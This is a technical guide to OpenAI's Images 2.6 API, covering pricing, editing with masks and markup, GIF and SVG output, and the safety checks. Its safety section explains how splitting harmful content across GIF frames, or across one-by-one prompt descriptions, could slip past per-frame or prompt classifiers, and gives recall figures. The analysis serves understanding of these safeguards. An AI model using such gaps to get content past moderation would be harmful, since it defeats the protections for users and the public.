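In a hypothetical edit that uses 100 tokens of text, 1,000 tokens of image input and 4,000 tokens of output, the text costs $0.0005, the image input $0.008 and the output $0.12, for a total of $0.1285. The output accounts for 93% of the total. Shortening the prompt would save almost nothing, since even a prompt ten times as long would add less than half a cent.

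The cached rates apply to input that OpenAI's system has recently processed and can reuse. They are a quarter of the standard price, but input is a small part of the bill. If all the input in the example came from the cache, the total would fall from $0.1285 to $0.1221, a saving of 5%.

Users of 2.6 may not get cached prices at all. For gpt-image-2 and version 2.5, OpenAI applies those prices only to images made through the Responses API, not to direct requests to the Images API. OpenAI hasn't said whether the same rule covers 2.6, but its documentation describes 2.6 only in the Images API. If it does, no 2.6 requests currently qualify for cached prices, and it is safer to budget without them.

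Before a request, a developer can use OpenAI's calculator to estimate the token count for a chosen quality and size. One of its estimates for a 2.6 image is 824 output tokens, or $0.02472. After a request, the response includes a usage record with separate token counts for text and images, which the developer can put into the formula.

Segmind's published counts for version 2.5 show how strongly the quality setting affects the price. The figures below are for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image and include only the output. The count for max is gpt-image-2's count at high, because the two are equal according to the forum post.

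| Quality in version 2.5 | Output tokens | One picture | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 200 | $0.006 | $6.00 |
| medium | 443 | $0.013 | $13.29 |
| high | 1,760 | $0.053 | $52.80 |
| max | about 7,028 | $0.211 | $210.84 |

An image at max quality costs about 35 times as much as one at low. The counts for 2.6 may differ, so these prices are only a rough guide to the range. Because the range is so wide, choosing the lowest acceptable quality is likely to save far more than any other decision about the request.

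Size affects cost less predictably. At high quality, the landscape picture in Segmind's test cost about 4.1 cents, while the smaller square one cost 5.3 cents. OpenAI confirms that a larger picture can sometimes use fewer tokens than a smaller or square one. Developers who can choose the shape can save money by trying a few sizes in the calculator.

Each partial image shown as a preview adds 100 output tokens, or $0.003. Three previews add less than a cent, which hardly matters for a picture at max. A 200-token draft arrives in a few seconds and hardly needs a preview, and three would raise its price from $0.006 to $0.015.

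There is no separate fee for complexity. Extra planning could still produce extra billable tokens, but it probably doesn't, because the calculator has no field for complexity level. Developers can check by sending the same request at low and high complexity, with quality and size fixed, and comparing the usage records.

OpenAI may also add a 10% surcharge for customers who need their data processed in a particular region. The surcharge applies to eligible models released since 5 March 2026, but the general terms don't specify whether the image models are eligible.

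### Why the same rates can lead to different costs

In its notes on 2.5, OpenAI warns that equal token rates "don't mean equal cost per image", since the number of tokens per image can vary with the model and the quality setting.

OpenAI's calculator has a single entry for the two 2.6 models, which suggests that Flare and Sunburst use the same number of output tokens for a given quality and size. Their costs could differ more if they need different quality settings to produce an acceptable image. If a product picture is acceptable from Sunburst at medium but only at high from Flare, it would cost 1.3 cents with Sunburst and 5.3 cents with Flare, based on the 2.5 token counts.

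Failed pictures increase both the time and the cost of getting a usable one. If both models charge 3 cents per picture and succeed at the invented rates used earlier (60% for Flare and 90% for Sunburst), a usable picture costs 3 / 0.6 = 5 cents from Flare and 3 / 0.9 = 3.3 cents from Sunburst. Flare was still faster per usable picture at those rates, but it costs more because more of its pictures fail.

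Edits are harder to budget for than new pictures because the calculator covers only output, not the images sent with each edit. According to the forum post, OpenAI had not documented as of September how many tokens an input image uses in version 2.5. Developers also pay for the picture again each time they send it back for another change. At the 1,000 input tokens assumed above, five rounds would add 4 cents for input, plus the price of five new pictures. The only reliable way to estimate the cost is to run a typical session and add up its usage records.

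### Where requests can go

Both 2.6 models work through the Images API, at the address /v1/images/generations for new pictures and /v1/images/edits for changes to existing ones.

The Responses API did not support 2.6 at launch, and OpenAI's changelog records no change by 24 November. In early December, OpenAI's instructions for generating images through Responses still listed only the 2.5 models, so 2.6 probably doesn't work there yet.

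A chatbot can still use 2.6 with some extra programming. The developer writes a function that sends a request to the Images API, and the language model calls that function when a user wants a picture. In Responses, the language model also rewrites the user's request into a fuller prompt, decides whether to edit the last picture or start a new one, and keeps track of earlier pictures in the conversation. With 2.6, the developer's own code has to handle these steps.

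It is unclear whether the 2.6 models work with the Batch API, OpenAI's service for large jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. OpenAI lists both Images API endpoints among those that Batch accepts, but doesn't specify which models. The April changelog entry for gpt-image-2 mentioned Batch and a 50% discount, but the entry for 2.6 mentions neither.

The price list suggests otherwise. By 21 November OpenAI had a second set of rates for Flare and Sunburst at half the standard ones: $2.50 for text input, $4 for image input and $15 for image output. These are most likely Batch rates, because the only image model with half-price rates in OpenAI's September list was gpt-image-2, and its discount was for Batch. They would cut the 13-cent example to 6.4 cents. A shop that regenerates its catalogue overnight has good reason to try a batch of two or three pictures before paying full price for thousands.

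## Editing with reference images, masks and markup

An edit request goes to /v1/images/edits with a prompt and at least one image. Developers also use this endpoint to make new images based on existing ones. In one example, OpenAI sends photographs of a body lotion, a bath bomb, an incense kit and some soap, and asks for a gift basket containing all four, with a ribbon and the label "Relax & Unwind". The photographs only show the model what the products look like.

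### What goes into a request and what comes back

A request can include up to 16 images, according to OpenAI's *Create image edit* reference page. The developer can supply each image as an uploaded file, a web address, or the ID of a file already stored with OpenAI. The image to be edited should come first, because a mask or markup applies only to the first image. Any others are reference images.

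Developers assign each image a role, such as "style" or "product", in the prompt, because the request has no field for it. OpenAI advises identifying each image by number and purpose. In one of its examples, the first image shows a woman in a scene and the second shows a dog. The instruction is to place the dog from the second image next to the woman in image 1, match the lighting, and change nothing else. Without the numbers, it would be unclear which photograph's setting to keep.

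A reference image can also supply just one quality, such as its style. In another example, OpenAI sends a piece of pixel art and asks for a man on a motorcycle in the same style, on a white background.

The prompt should also state what to change and what to keep. OpenAI recommends writing "change only X", then listing the details to preserve, such as a person's identity, the layout or the labels. For small edits, it suggests adding saturation, contrast, camera angle and surrounding objects to the list. An edit can brighten the picture or slightly shift the camera angle even when it keeps every object.

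The list of things the model must not change can be long. In one OpenAI example, the model receives a photograph of a woman and three pictures of clothing to dress her in. The prompt requests the change in a few words. Most of the rest tells the model to preserve her face, skin tone, body shape, pose, expression and hair, along with the background and framing, and not to add accessories, text or logos.

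The API returns the edited picture as base64 text, which the developer's program converts back into an image file. Developers can request up to ten versions. If they don't name a model, the API uses 2.5 Sunburst rather than a 2.6 model. The response doesn't list what changed, so a person or another program has to compare the result with the original.

### Three ways to show where a change belongs

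Words alone are enough when a short phrase picks out one object. In its guide to the 2.5 models, Runware, a company that resells access to AI models, shows six glass jars with wooden lids and asks Sunburst to change only the lid of the tallest jar to matte black. If all six jars were the same height, the developer would need a phrase such as "the third jar from the left", and the model could miscount.

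A mask marks the area to edit instead of describing it in words. It is a second image of the same size and format as the first, with an alpha channel. By OpenAI's long-standing convention, the transparent part covers the area that may change. A short script from OpenAI turns a black-and-white drawing into a mask by making the black parts transparent. OpenAI's example uses a mask with a photograph of a sunlit lounge with a pool, and the prompt asks for a flamingo in the pool.

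With these models, a mask doesn't protect everything outside it, though people who have used photo-editing software may expect it to. OpenAI describes masking as "entirely prompt-based" and says the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. In a masked edit of a flamingo in a pool, for example, the flamingo's wing could extend past the edge of the masked area, and the tiles beside the pool could change too.

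Markup works more like drawing on a print with a red pen. ChatGPT users could already place comments on pictures or sketch on them in September, when OpenAI released version 2.5. Developers got an equivalent in the API on 4 November. They send it in four steps:

1. Keep the original picture unmarked and send it as the first image.
2. Draw circles, sketches or other marks on a separate transparent PNG with the same width and height.
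3. Send that PNG in the request's markup field.
4. Describe the change in the prompt, along with the details to preserve.

The sizes of the photograph and the drawing must match "after orientation". Phones often store a picture sideways with an instruction to rotate it for display, so the drawing has to match the upright version. Each image can contain up to 16,777,216 pixels, or 4,096 by 4,096 for a square, and the drawing's file can't exceed 50 MB. Markup costs nothing beyond the usual token rates.

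OpenAI demonstrates the method with a kitchen photograph in which a striped vase is circled in red. The prompt asks the model to recolour the circled vase solid cobalt blue, leave its shape, the dried stems and the rest of the kitchen unchanged, and "remove the red circle from the finished photo". OpenAI reports that both Flare and Sunburst turned the vase blue, kept the stems and removed the circle.

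Because the prompt asked the model to remove the circle, the example doesn't show whether the models would remove marks without being told. The request would make little sense unless the model treats the circle as part of the input image, so a developer who omits that request risks getting a blue vase with the red circle still around it.

OpenAI confirms in its changelog that markup also works with supported 2.5 models. The markup field's description on the reference page for edits mentions only 2.5, but this is probably an oversight, because OpenAI's code for the vase uses 2.6 Flare.

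| | Words alone | Mask | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer adds | Nothing | An image with a transparent area | A transparent PNG with marks on it |
| What it shows | An object, by name | An area | A place, and sometimes a shape to draw |
| Most useful when | One phrase picks out the object | The area has no obvious name, such as an empty patch of wall | Several objects look alike |
| Main risk | The model picks the wrong object | The change spills over the edge | Marks remain in the picture |
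| Available in the Responses API (2.5 only) | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer can't send a mask and markup in the same request. Reference images, masks and markup all depend on the prompt. For example, a mask or a circle can show where a vase is, but the developer has to say in the prompt that it should become blue.

### Why details drift over repeated edits

An image model edits a picture by redrawing all of it, including the parts meant to stay the same. In ordinary photo-editing software, a designer who selects a lid and recolours it changes only the pixels in the lid. OpenAI's warning that the model may not follow a mask's edge exactly is consistent with the model redrawing everything, because a model that copied the pixels outside the mask would follow the edge exactly.

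The redrawn parts are usually close to the original but not identical. Small lettering is especially vulnerable, because a label can look plausible even when a letter is slightly wrong. Reflections, stitching and the exact shape of a logo carry a similar risk.

The next edit starts from the redrawn picture. If the first edit turned an "8" on the label into a "3", nothing in the second edit's input shows that it was an "8", unless the developer sends the original again or spells out the text. Gradual changes are harder to notice. If each edit made the colours 2% more saturated, the difference between one picture and the next would be hard to see, but after ten edits the saturation would be about 22% higher (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). It is therefore better to compare each result with the original photograph than with the previous version.

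When OpenAI launched 2.6, it promised that the models would keep "characters, products, and brand details consistent as you edit". But OpenAI also warns in its image generation guide that GPT Image models may "occasionally struggle" to keep recurring characters or brand elements consistent across several generations. It left this warning in place when it added the new models to the guide. The warning covers the whole family, so it doesn't show how often 2.6 has the problem.

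Users of older models had the same problem. Luma's *GPT Image 2: Complete Guide*, which covers the April model, lists falling quality over repeated edits among the model's weaknesses and recommends upscaling the picture between edits. Upscaling enlarges and sharpens an image, which can help with blur, but it can't restore a letter that has already changed.

OpenAI's main remedies are making one change per turn, repeating the details that must stay the same, and compositing (combining parts of two pictures in image-editing software). For illustrated books, OpenAI also suggests making a reference picture of the main character and reusing it for each new scene. The same approach should help with products, since developers can include the original photograph as a reference with every edit.

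Making one change per turn shows which instruction caused a problem, but three changes then require three redrawings instead of one. If each edit left everything else intact 97% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, all three would do so 91% of the time. Putting all three changes into one prompt avoids the extra redrawings, but if one change fails, the developer may have to redo the other two as well. A sensible compromise is to save every approved picture and return to the latest one after a failed edit.

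### A product photograph through three turns

OpenAI's example of a longer edit starts with a photograph of a shampoo bottle. The first request puts the bottle on a highway billboard at sunset with the headline "Fresh and clean". The second sends back the billboard image with the prompt "Make it look like a winter evening with snowfall." That prompt doesn't mention the bottle, its label or the headline, although OpenAI advises repeating important details if the picture drifts. OpenAI shows the results but doesn't report whether the label stayed the same.

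In a hypothetical example, a company has a studio photograph of a jam jar with a white lid and a label that reads "Apricot 340 g". It wants a new background, a green lid and a headline.

| Turn | Images sent | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The studio photograph | Change only the background to a wooden breakfast table. Keep the jar's position, size, lid, lighting and label. The label reads "Apricot 340 g". |
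| 2 | The approved picture from turn 1, then the studio photograph | Edit image 1. Use image 2 only as a reference for the label. Change only the lid from white to dark green. Keep the table, the jar, the lighting and the label "Apricot 340 g". |
| 3 | The approved picture from turn 2, then the studio photograph | Edit image 1. Use image 2 only as a reference for the label. Add the headline "Breakfast is ready" once, in the empty space above the jar. Keep everything else, including the label "Apricot 340 g". |

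The new background is the hardest of the three changes because it affects most of the picture. On a real breakfast table, morning sun would tint the white label yellow, but the prompt requires the model to keep the studio lighting on the jar, so the result may look slightly pasted together. A company that prefers a natural look can let the light on the label change and ask only for the same text and design.

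The lid is easy to name, so the second turn needs neither a mask nor markup. OpenAI recommends low complexity for small changes like this one. Whoever checks the result should look at the label first, even though the edit was to the lid.

OpenAI recommends asking for no extra text when exact wording matters, but in the third turn, "no other text in the picture" could lead the model to erase the label. Asking for "no other new text" is safer. The company could also skip this turn and add the headline in design software, which gives exact control over the lettering and avoids redrawing the jar again.

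Even with careful prompts, the label may change slightly. If every pixel of it must stay the same, OpenAI recommends compositing the approved edit into the original. After the first turn, a designer cuts the jar out of the studio photograph and lays it over the generated table. After the second, the designer copies only the green lid from the new picture, and after the third, only the headline. Each composite becomes the input for the next turn. The label in the finished advertisement then still has its original pixels from the photograph.

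Software usually blends the two pictures at the edge of the copied area to avoid a visible seam. For each pixel it calculates

**final value = *a* × original + (1 − *a*) × edited**

where *a* is 1 in areas that must stay the same, 0 in areas that come from the edit, and something in between along the edge. If a pixel at the edge has a brightness of 200 in the original and 180 in the edit, and *a* is 0.5, the result is 190. The label must lie entirely where *a* is 1.

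Compositing works only if the two pictures line up. If the model moves or slightly enlarges the jar, the original jar won't cover the redrawn one and a second outline may show behind it. The pictures also need the same dimensions. OpenAI's kitchen photograph is 1,200 by 900 pixels, but a developer can't request that size as output because 900 isn't a multiple of 16. Cropping the original to 1,200 by 896 before the first edit avoids the problem. Saving each stage as a PNG also helps, because JPEG loses a little detail with each save.

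### Testing whether edits stay consistent

OpenAI's evidence for 2.6 in its prompting guide is a set of example pictures. The vase edit is one of the more informative examples because OpenAI describes the outcome, but it shows only one result per model after a single edit. OpenAI tells readers to compare everything except the vase, the stems and the circle with the original themselves. TrustList's early search found no independent test to compare with these examples.

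The evidence for version 2.5 is similarly limited. The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, treated OpenAI's September statements about preserving details through successive edits as company claims. These claims don't show how much a given series of edits will improve.

A company that depends on consistent edits could test the models by sending ten product photographs through the same five edits, repeating each series several times with both Flare and Sunburst, and comparing every picture with its original. Text-recognition software can check the label, and a person can check the product's shape. Requiring identical pixels would be too strict because the model redraws the whole picture, so even a good edit will contain small differences.

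A small number of trials can miss a high failure rate. If the label survives 20 edits out of 20, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, since a model that fails that often would pass all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the label would survive five edits in a row less than half the time. After 100 successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, and the label would survive five edits in a row at least 86% of the time.

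## Animated GIFs and SVG files

An animated GIF is an image file that holds a series of pictures, called frames, and how long to show each one. A browser or chat app shows the frames in order, usually in a loop. With version 2.6, developers can ask the API for a finished GIF instead of making the frames one by one and joining them with other software.

People were already using ChatGPT to make GIFs frame by frame. *Creating Animated GIFs/WebPs Using ChatGPT*, a tutorial on OpenAI's developer forum, tells readers to request five or ten separate pictures, each showing the subject a little further along, and warns that ChatGPT will generally make only one at a time. Tom's Guide's *You can make GIFs using ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT delivering the GIF itself, but adds that readers might have to join their frames on GIPHY, a GIF-sharing website.

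GIF is an old format that allows at most 256 colours per frame, while a PNG or JPEG can use more than 16 million. A cartoon mascot in flat colours loses little, but a sunset may show bands where the sky should change gradually. Software can hide the bands by mixing dots of two available colours, which makes the picture look grainy. A company's brand colour may also look slightly wrong if the palette doesn't include it.

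### Keeping a subject the same from frame to frame

The small changes that build up over a series of edits are a bigger problem in an animation. At the API's default speed, a GIF shows five frames a second, so small differences between frames appear as flicker.

gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT can now turn text prompts and photos into animated GIFs* (2026) calls this consistency the key technical challenge in animation. It reports that, according to OpenAI, version 2.6 is consistent enough for flipbook-style animation, in which the subject stays recognisable throughout. That is a modest claim, since a cat can be recognisable in every frame while its stripes wander.

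Small shifts between frames are especially noticeable when the loop restarts. If a cat's ear drifted 2 pixels to the left with each frame, it would be 16 pixels out of place by the ninth frame and would then jump back. A 1.8-second loop plays about 33 times a minute, so viewers get many chances to notice the jump.

OpenAI illustrates the feature with a lantern animation by Sunburst, in which a monkey returns to its starting pose after 1.8 seconds. The example shows that Sunburst can make an animation that loops, but OpenAI chose it and doesn't say how many attempts it took.

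OpenAI doesn't explain how the model makes the frames. It may draw them all on one large sheet, which software then cuts up. The default of 9 frames and the maximum of 16 would fill a three-by-three and a four-by-four grid. Drawing the frames together would help with consistency, because the model could match each cat to the others on the sheet. This is only a guess, though, and the API also accepts numbers such as 7 and 11, which don't fill a grid neatly.

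### Making a GIF through the API

To make an animated GIF, developers set output_format to "gif". They can describe the animation in words alone or send a still image to the edit endpoint as a reference. In both cases, OpenAI advises describing the subject, the motion and the loop in the prompt.

For the jam jar in the earlier example, the prompt might be: "A band of morning light moves slowly across the breakfast table and fades. The jar, the lid and the label do not move or change. The last frame leads smoothly back to the first." Moving the light is safer than turning the jar, because the model would have to redraw the lettering on a turning jar at a new angle in every frame.

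A sketch can go to the edit address in the same way. For turning a drawing into a realistic still, OpenAI advises asking the model to preserve the layout and proportions and not to add new elements. That advice probably applies to GIFs too, though OpenAI shows no example of a sketch becoming one. The prompt should also specify whether to keep the look of the drawing, since the model could otherwise turn a pencil mascot into a glossy one.

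Two fields apply only to GIFs, and the size field has its own rule.

| Field | Values | Default |
|---|---|---|
| frame_count | 2 to 16 frames | 9 |
| frame_duration_ms | 20 to 2,000 milliseconds per frame | 200 |
| size | auto, or a width and height that are multiples of 16 | auto |

The API rounds the frame duration to the nearest 10 milliseconds because GIF files store delays in hundredths of a second. There is no field for the total length, which is the number of frames multiplied by the frame duration.

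| Frames | Time per frame | Frames per second | Length of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 ms | 5 | 1.8 seconds |
| 16 | 80 ms | 12.5 | 1.28 seconds |
| 16 | 40 ms | 25 | 0.64 seconds |
| 16 | 2,000 ms | 0.5 | 32 seconds |

An animation with only 16 frames can be smooth or long, but not both. At 25 frames per second, close to the rate of cinema film, it ends after about two-thirds of a second. At 32 seconds, it shows each frame for an average of two seconds, like a slide show. These limits suit a waving mascot, a blinking sign or steam over a cup much better than a scene with several events in sequence.

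The size field sets the dimensions of each frame. OpenAI caps the total pixels in a request, counting every frame of every animation, but doesn't publish the cap for GIFs. If it were the same as for a still image, 8,294,400 pixels, nine square frames could each be up to 960 by 960 pixels, and sixteen up to 720 by 720. A request over the cap needs fewer frames, smaller frames or fewer animations. If size is set to "auto", the API picks a frame size that fits.

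GIF requests don't support streaming or partial images. OpenAI doesn't say how long an animation typically takes, but it warns that its image models can take up to two minutes on complex prompts. Developers building apps around GIFs should probably design the waiting screen for a delay that long.

Developers shouldn't count on transparent GIFs, because OpenAI's instructions for transparent backgrounds cover only PNG and WebP. The GIF format allows transparent pixels, but each pixel must be either fully transparent or fully opaque, so fur and soft shadows get jagged edges. For a mascot on a web page, a simple solution is to ask for a plain background in the page's colour and check that the GIF's palette has reproduced it.

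### What ChatGPT adds

In ChatGPT, users can set a finished GIF's playback speed from 0.5x to 2x and edit individual frames, according to *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for* (Oberoi, 2026). The API has no equivalent controls.

| | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A prompt, or still images | A prompt, or uploaded photos |
| Speed | Chosen before generation, in milliseconds per frame | Adjustable afterwards, from 0.5x to 2x |
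| Changing one frame | Only with other software | Built in |
| Reference image | Named in every request | Uploaded once and kept for later edits |

Developers can do without the speed control. The delays between frames are numbers in the file, so developers can change them with ordinary GIF software without altering the pictures or paying for a new generation. Slowing a GIF down doesn't add frames, though, so the movement looks choppier. At half speed, a 1.8-second loop with nine frames takes 3.6 seconds and shows only 2.5 frames a second.

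Repairing one frame takes more work. A developer can extract the bad frame, send it to the API for editing, and put the result back. A 512 by 512 pixel frame is smaller than any still the API will produce, so the developer has to request 1,024 by 1,024 and halve the result's width and height. Pasting only the repaired area into the original frame keeps the rest of the image from flickering.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* describes a trial in ChatGPT, not the API. The day after the release, Graham Barlow tried the GIF feature on a photo of the writer's cat, using a fairly simple Halloween-themed prompt. Barlow thought GIFs were the more immediately interesting of ChatGPT's two new features, but that the stored reference image could become more useful in the long run. It might, for example, help a company that wants to animate the same mascot repeatedly.

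Trying the feature on a single pet can show whether it is fun to use, but not how often it fails. Few viewers would notice if one of a cat's markings changed, whereas a customer might well notice a changed label on a jar. ChatGPT may also use different settings from the API's defaults. No one seems to have published how often frames from Flare or Sunburst flicker, or which model does better.

Developers can roughly count the flaws in a batch of GIFs by stepping through them frame by frame, comparing each frame with the next and the last with the first. Shorter animations should be free of flaws more often. If each frame independently had a 2% chance of a visible flaw, 83% of nine-frame GIFs would be clean (0.98⁹), compared with 72% of sixteen-frame ones (0.98¹⁶).

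### What an SVG file contains

PNG, JPEG and GIF files all store pictures as a grid of coloured pixels. An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file stores text instructions for drawing the picture. For example, `<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>` draws a red circle with a radius of 40 units, centred 50 units from the left and 50 from the top.

A browser recalculates the pixels each time it displays the SVG file, so the circle has a clean edge on both a phone and a billboard. If a PNG of the same circle is 100 pixels wide and is stretched across a display 4,000 pixels wide, each original pixel fills a 40-by-40 block, and the edge looks jagged or blurred.

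SVGs are also easy to change. A designer can turn the circle green by replacing one word, without changing anything else in the picture, which no prompt to an image model can guarantee. But the text has to follow strict rules, so a small error can do more damage than in a PNG, where a single wrong pixel would hardly matter. The AI news site gentic.news points out in an article about the language model GPT-5.5 that a single misplaced tag can break the entire image.

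### How the API produces one

OpenAI says the API creates an SVG by first making an ordinary picture, which it calls a "reference image" even though the developer doesn't supply it. A separate "authoring model" then uses the picture to produce the SVG, so Flare and Sunburst apparently don't write the SVG themselves. OpenAI charges for the authoring model's tokens at that model's own rate, on top of the cost of the picture.

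OpenAI's guide doesn't name the authoring model or describe how it works. The model produces the SVG as tokens, so it is probably a language model that takes images as input. Conventional tracing software follows the edges of coloured areas and can turn a plain circle into dozens of short curves. A model that recognises the circle could instead write the single line above. OpenAI doesn't say how often the model does this, or whether it also receives the developer's prompt.

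Language models can also write SVG code from a description without first generating a picture, which is the subject of the gentic.news article. The model then has to compose the scene and write the coordinates at the same time. OpenAI's two steps separate these jobs, so the authoring model has a picture to copy. The drawback is that errors can enter at either step, since the picture may not match the prompt and the SVG may not match the picture.

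The quality setting controls only the intermediate picture, not the authoring model that redraws it as an SVG. Raising the quality may help if small shapes come out muddled, but it won't necessarily help if the authoring model simplifies a good picture too much. OpenAI describes no way to get the picture back along with the SVG, so developers can't easily tell which step failed. The choice between Flare and Sunburst probably also matters less than usual if the same authoring model redraws both models' pictures.

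SVG output works only for new pictures. The edit endpoint can't return an SVG or accept one as the image to edit. A company with a pencil sketch of its logo therefore can't send the sketch and get an SVG back. It can instead describe the design in words, or have the model turn the sketch into a clean PNG, then trace the PNG in a vector design tool such as Linearity. Each SVG request returns one image, with no streaming, previews or compression setting.

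### Which pictures suit the format, and what to check

OpenAI recommends SVG for graphics that need editable paths, shapes and colours, such as icons and illustrations. SVG should also suit simple charts and diagrams. It doesn't suit photographs, because imitating hair, clouds and brickwork would take thousands of tiny shapes, and the file would be larger than a JPEG and look worse.

OpenAI's SVG example is a logo for an invented bakery, Field & Flour, made once with Flare and once with Sunburst. In the version 2.5 guide, the prompt for the same bakery asked for "clean, vector-like shapes", a strong silhouette, minimal strokes and no gradients unless essential. The output then was a PNG, but these are good instructions for an SVG because they keep the number of shapes small. OpenAI doesn't comment on how well the two SVG logos turned out. TrustList did an early search for independent tests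 and found nothing on SVG files.

A developer should first open the file in a browser and in the design software that colleagues will use, since programs differ in which SVG features they support. Viewing the picture both very small and very large also helps, because a gap of half a unit between two shapes may be invisible in a small icon but obvious on a shop sign.

The next check is the file's structure, because a file can look right and still be awkward to edit. A designer can recolour the bakery's loaf with one click if it is a single shape, but may find it quicker to redraw a loaf made of 60 overlapping fragments. The file should also have a viewBox, an attribute that defines the drawing's coordinates and lets it scale to fit the available space. If there is a full-size rectangle behind the logo, it will show up as a coloured box on any page that uses the logo.

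An SVG can store a word as text in a named font or as the outlines of its letters. Text is easy to correct, but a computer without that font will display the logo in a different one. Outlines look the same everywhere, but fixing a spelling mistake means redrawing the letters. OpenAI doesn't specify which kind the API returns, so lettering needs a separate check.

SVG files can contain scripts, links to outside files and embedded photographs. OpenAI says that the API's SVGs are static and support none of these. This removes the most common security concern with the format and means that the API's SVGs can't simply be PNGs in an SVG wrapper. A website that accepts SVGs from its users should still scan every upload for scripts, because an upload may not have come straight from the API.

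## Safety checks and marks of origin

OpenAI published a safety report, called a system card, with each of its two image releases this autumn. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the card for Images 2.6 covers capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and the marks that show where an image came from. The September card for version 2.5 describes the checks step by step and gives results for Flare and Sunburst.

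OpenAI has built up these safeguards over several versions. For its first image generator of this kind, OpenAI (2025) described three barriers: a chat model that could refuse a request, classifiers that could block the prompt, and further checks on the finished image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that version 2.0 rests on the same safety foundations as version 1.5, and in September OpenAI said that 2.5 rests on the same foundations as 2.0. Version 2.6 probably does too.

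### From the prompt to the finished picture

As described earlier, version 2.5 has a language model that screens requests for safety and a second safety model that checks the input and the finished picture. Stopping a request at the first check avoids generating a picture, but the words alone don't always show what a request is for. For example, "Put this person in the second photograph" could be a family joke or an attempt to fake evidence, depending on the two photographs.

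The second model, which OpenAI calls a "safety reasoning model", assesses the uploaded images and the prompt together. OpenAI trained it to infer the user's intent, because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary instruction can together produce a compromising fake image.

Image models add things the request didn't ask for, like the desk and books in Willison's raccoon picture, so checking the finished picture catches problems that checking the request could not.

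OpenAI identified convincing fakes of real people, places and events as the main new danger in version 2.5, because its pictures were more realistic. ChatGPT's saved reference images, new in 2.6, make it easier to reuse a real person's face. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Images 2.6 Explained* (2026), a guide for communications teams, recommends agreeing on a consent rule before anyone saves a photograph of a colleague. Developers who use the API need a similar rule for photographs their customers upload.

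### Which checks apply to the API

OpenAI doesn't separate the 2.5 checks for ChatGPT from those for the API. It tested the whole system with both API models, so direct requests presumably go through all the stages above.

The main difference is the chat model, which OpenAI described in 2025 as the first line of defence in both ChatGPT and the API. But the only documented way to use the 2.6 models is through the Images API, where a program sends a prompt without holding a conversation. The language model that screens requests may serve the same purpose there, though the developer never exchanges messages with it.

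In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using gpt-image-2, the April model, complained that the API refused pictures that ChatGPT always made, even with the API's "moderation" setting at "low". The prompt described a fictional television fitness show with clothed presenters. According to the API's error message, the request was blocked at the output stage for sexual content.

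The developer considered this a false alarm, and it may have been, but the API didn't return the picture, so the developer couldn't see what the safety model had flagged. ChatGPT's chat model may also have rewritten the prompt in a way that led to a different picture. Developers can at least use the stage and category in these messages to explain refusals to customers and count how often harmless-looking requests fail.

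### Why motion is harder to check

According to Digital Matters, OpenAI's card for 2.6 warns that GIFs bring risks that still images don't, such as "harmful meaning conveyed across frames".

A safety check that looks at each frame separately could miss an assault that is clear only from the sequence. For example, one frame might show two people at the top of a staircase, the next an outstretched arm, and the third one of the people lying at the bottom. Each frame could be innocent on its own, so the check could pass all three. It could also block a frame of someone falling, even though the next frame shows a trampoline.

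Companies that make video generators have the same difficulty. Runway, for example, is preparing a model that shows video to the user while still generating it. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes how Runway sends frames from the stream to a fast safety model and stops the stream if that model finds a problem. Runway then checks the whole video before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context.

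OpenAI has an easier task because a GIF has at most 16 frames and the API doesn't stream GIFs, so OpenAI can examine the complete animation before the developer receives it. The safety model still has to account for what changes from one frame to the next.

### What the GIF test found

OpenAI's test of its GIF safeguards gave an overall recall of 77.7%. Recall is a simple fraction:

**recall = violating GIFs caught ÷ all violating GIFs in the test**

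In a set like OpenAI's, the check would miss 223 of every 1,000 violating GIFs, which is a high miss rate for a safeguard that people might rely on alone.

If the test covered the whole system, all 223 would reach a user, but if it covered only the finished GIFs, the prompt check would stop some of those requests earlier. The checks may also miss the same cases. A prompt that describes harmless moments one by one could get past a language model for the same reason that harmless frames get past an image check.

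An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between kinds of content. If recall were 95% on half the test set and 60.4% on the other half, the average would still be 77.7%. Developers building apps for children or political campaigns would need to know which half includes the harmful content their apps are likely to encounter.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, which matter just as much to a business. Suppose an app's users request 100,000 GIFs a month, 50 of which break the rules. At a recall of 77.7%, the check would catch about 39 and miss about 11. If it also wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless GIFs, about 1,000 requests from innocent users would fail. OpenAI could catch some of the 11 by making the check stricter, but that would probably block more harmless GIFs too.

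For a company that publishes a few animations a week, the simplest extra safeguard is to have someone watch each one before it goes out. An app that shows users' GIFs to other users can't do that for every file, but it could run a second, independent check on the complete animation and let users report what both checks miss.

### How often version 2.5 showed unsafe pictures

For still images, OpenAI tested version 2.5 with difficult prompts written to produce pictures that break its rules. Each prompt had one of three outcomes: the model drew a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the prompt or the picture, or an unsafe picture got through.

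| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93.2% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |

The last column isn't in OpenAI's card but follows from the two before it. Flare showed fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0 because it drew harmless ones more often; the safeguards blocked almost the same share of unsafe pictures for both models. With Sunburst, the safeguards also blocked a slightly larger share.

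That column is also the closest approximation of recall in the September results, though it overstates recall if some of the blocked requests would have produced harmless pictures. It is between 93% and 95% for still images, well above the 77.7% for GIFs. The gap is consistent with motion being harder to check, but it can't show how much harder, because the two tests used different material and may have counted blocks differently.

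The share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture varied by subject:

| Subject | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
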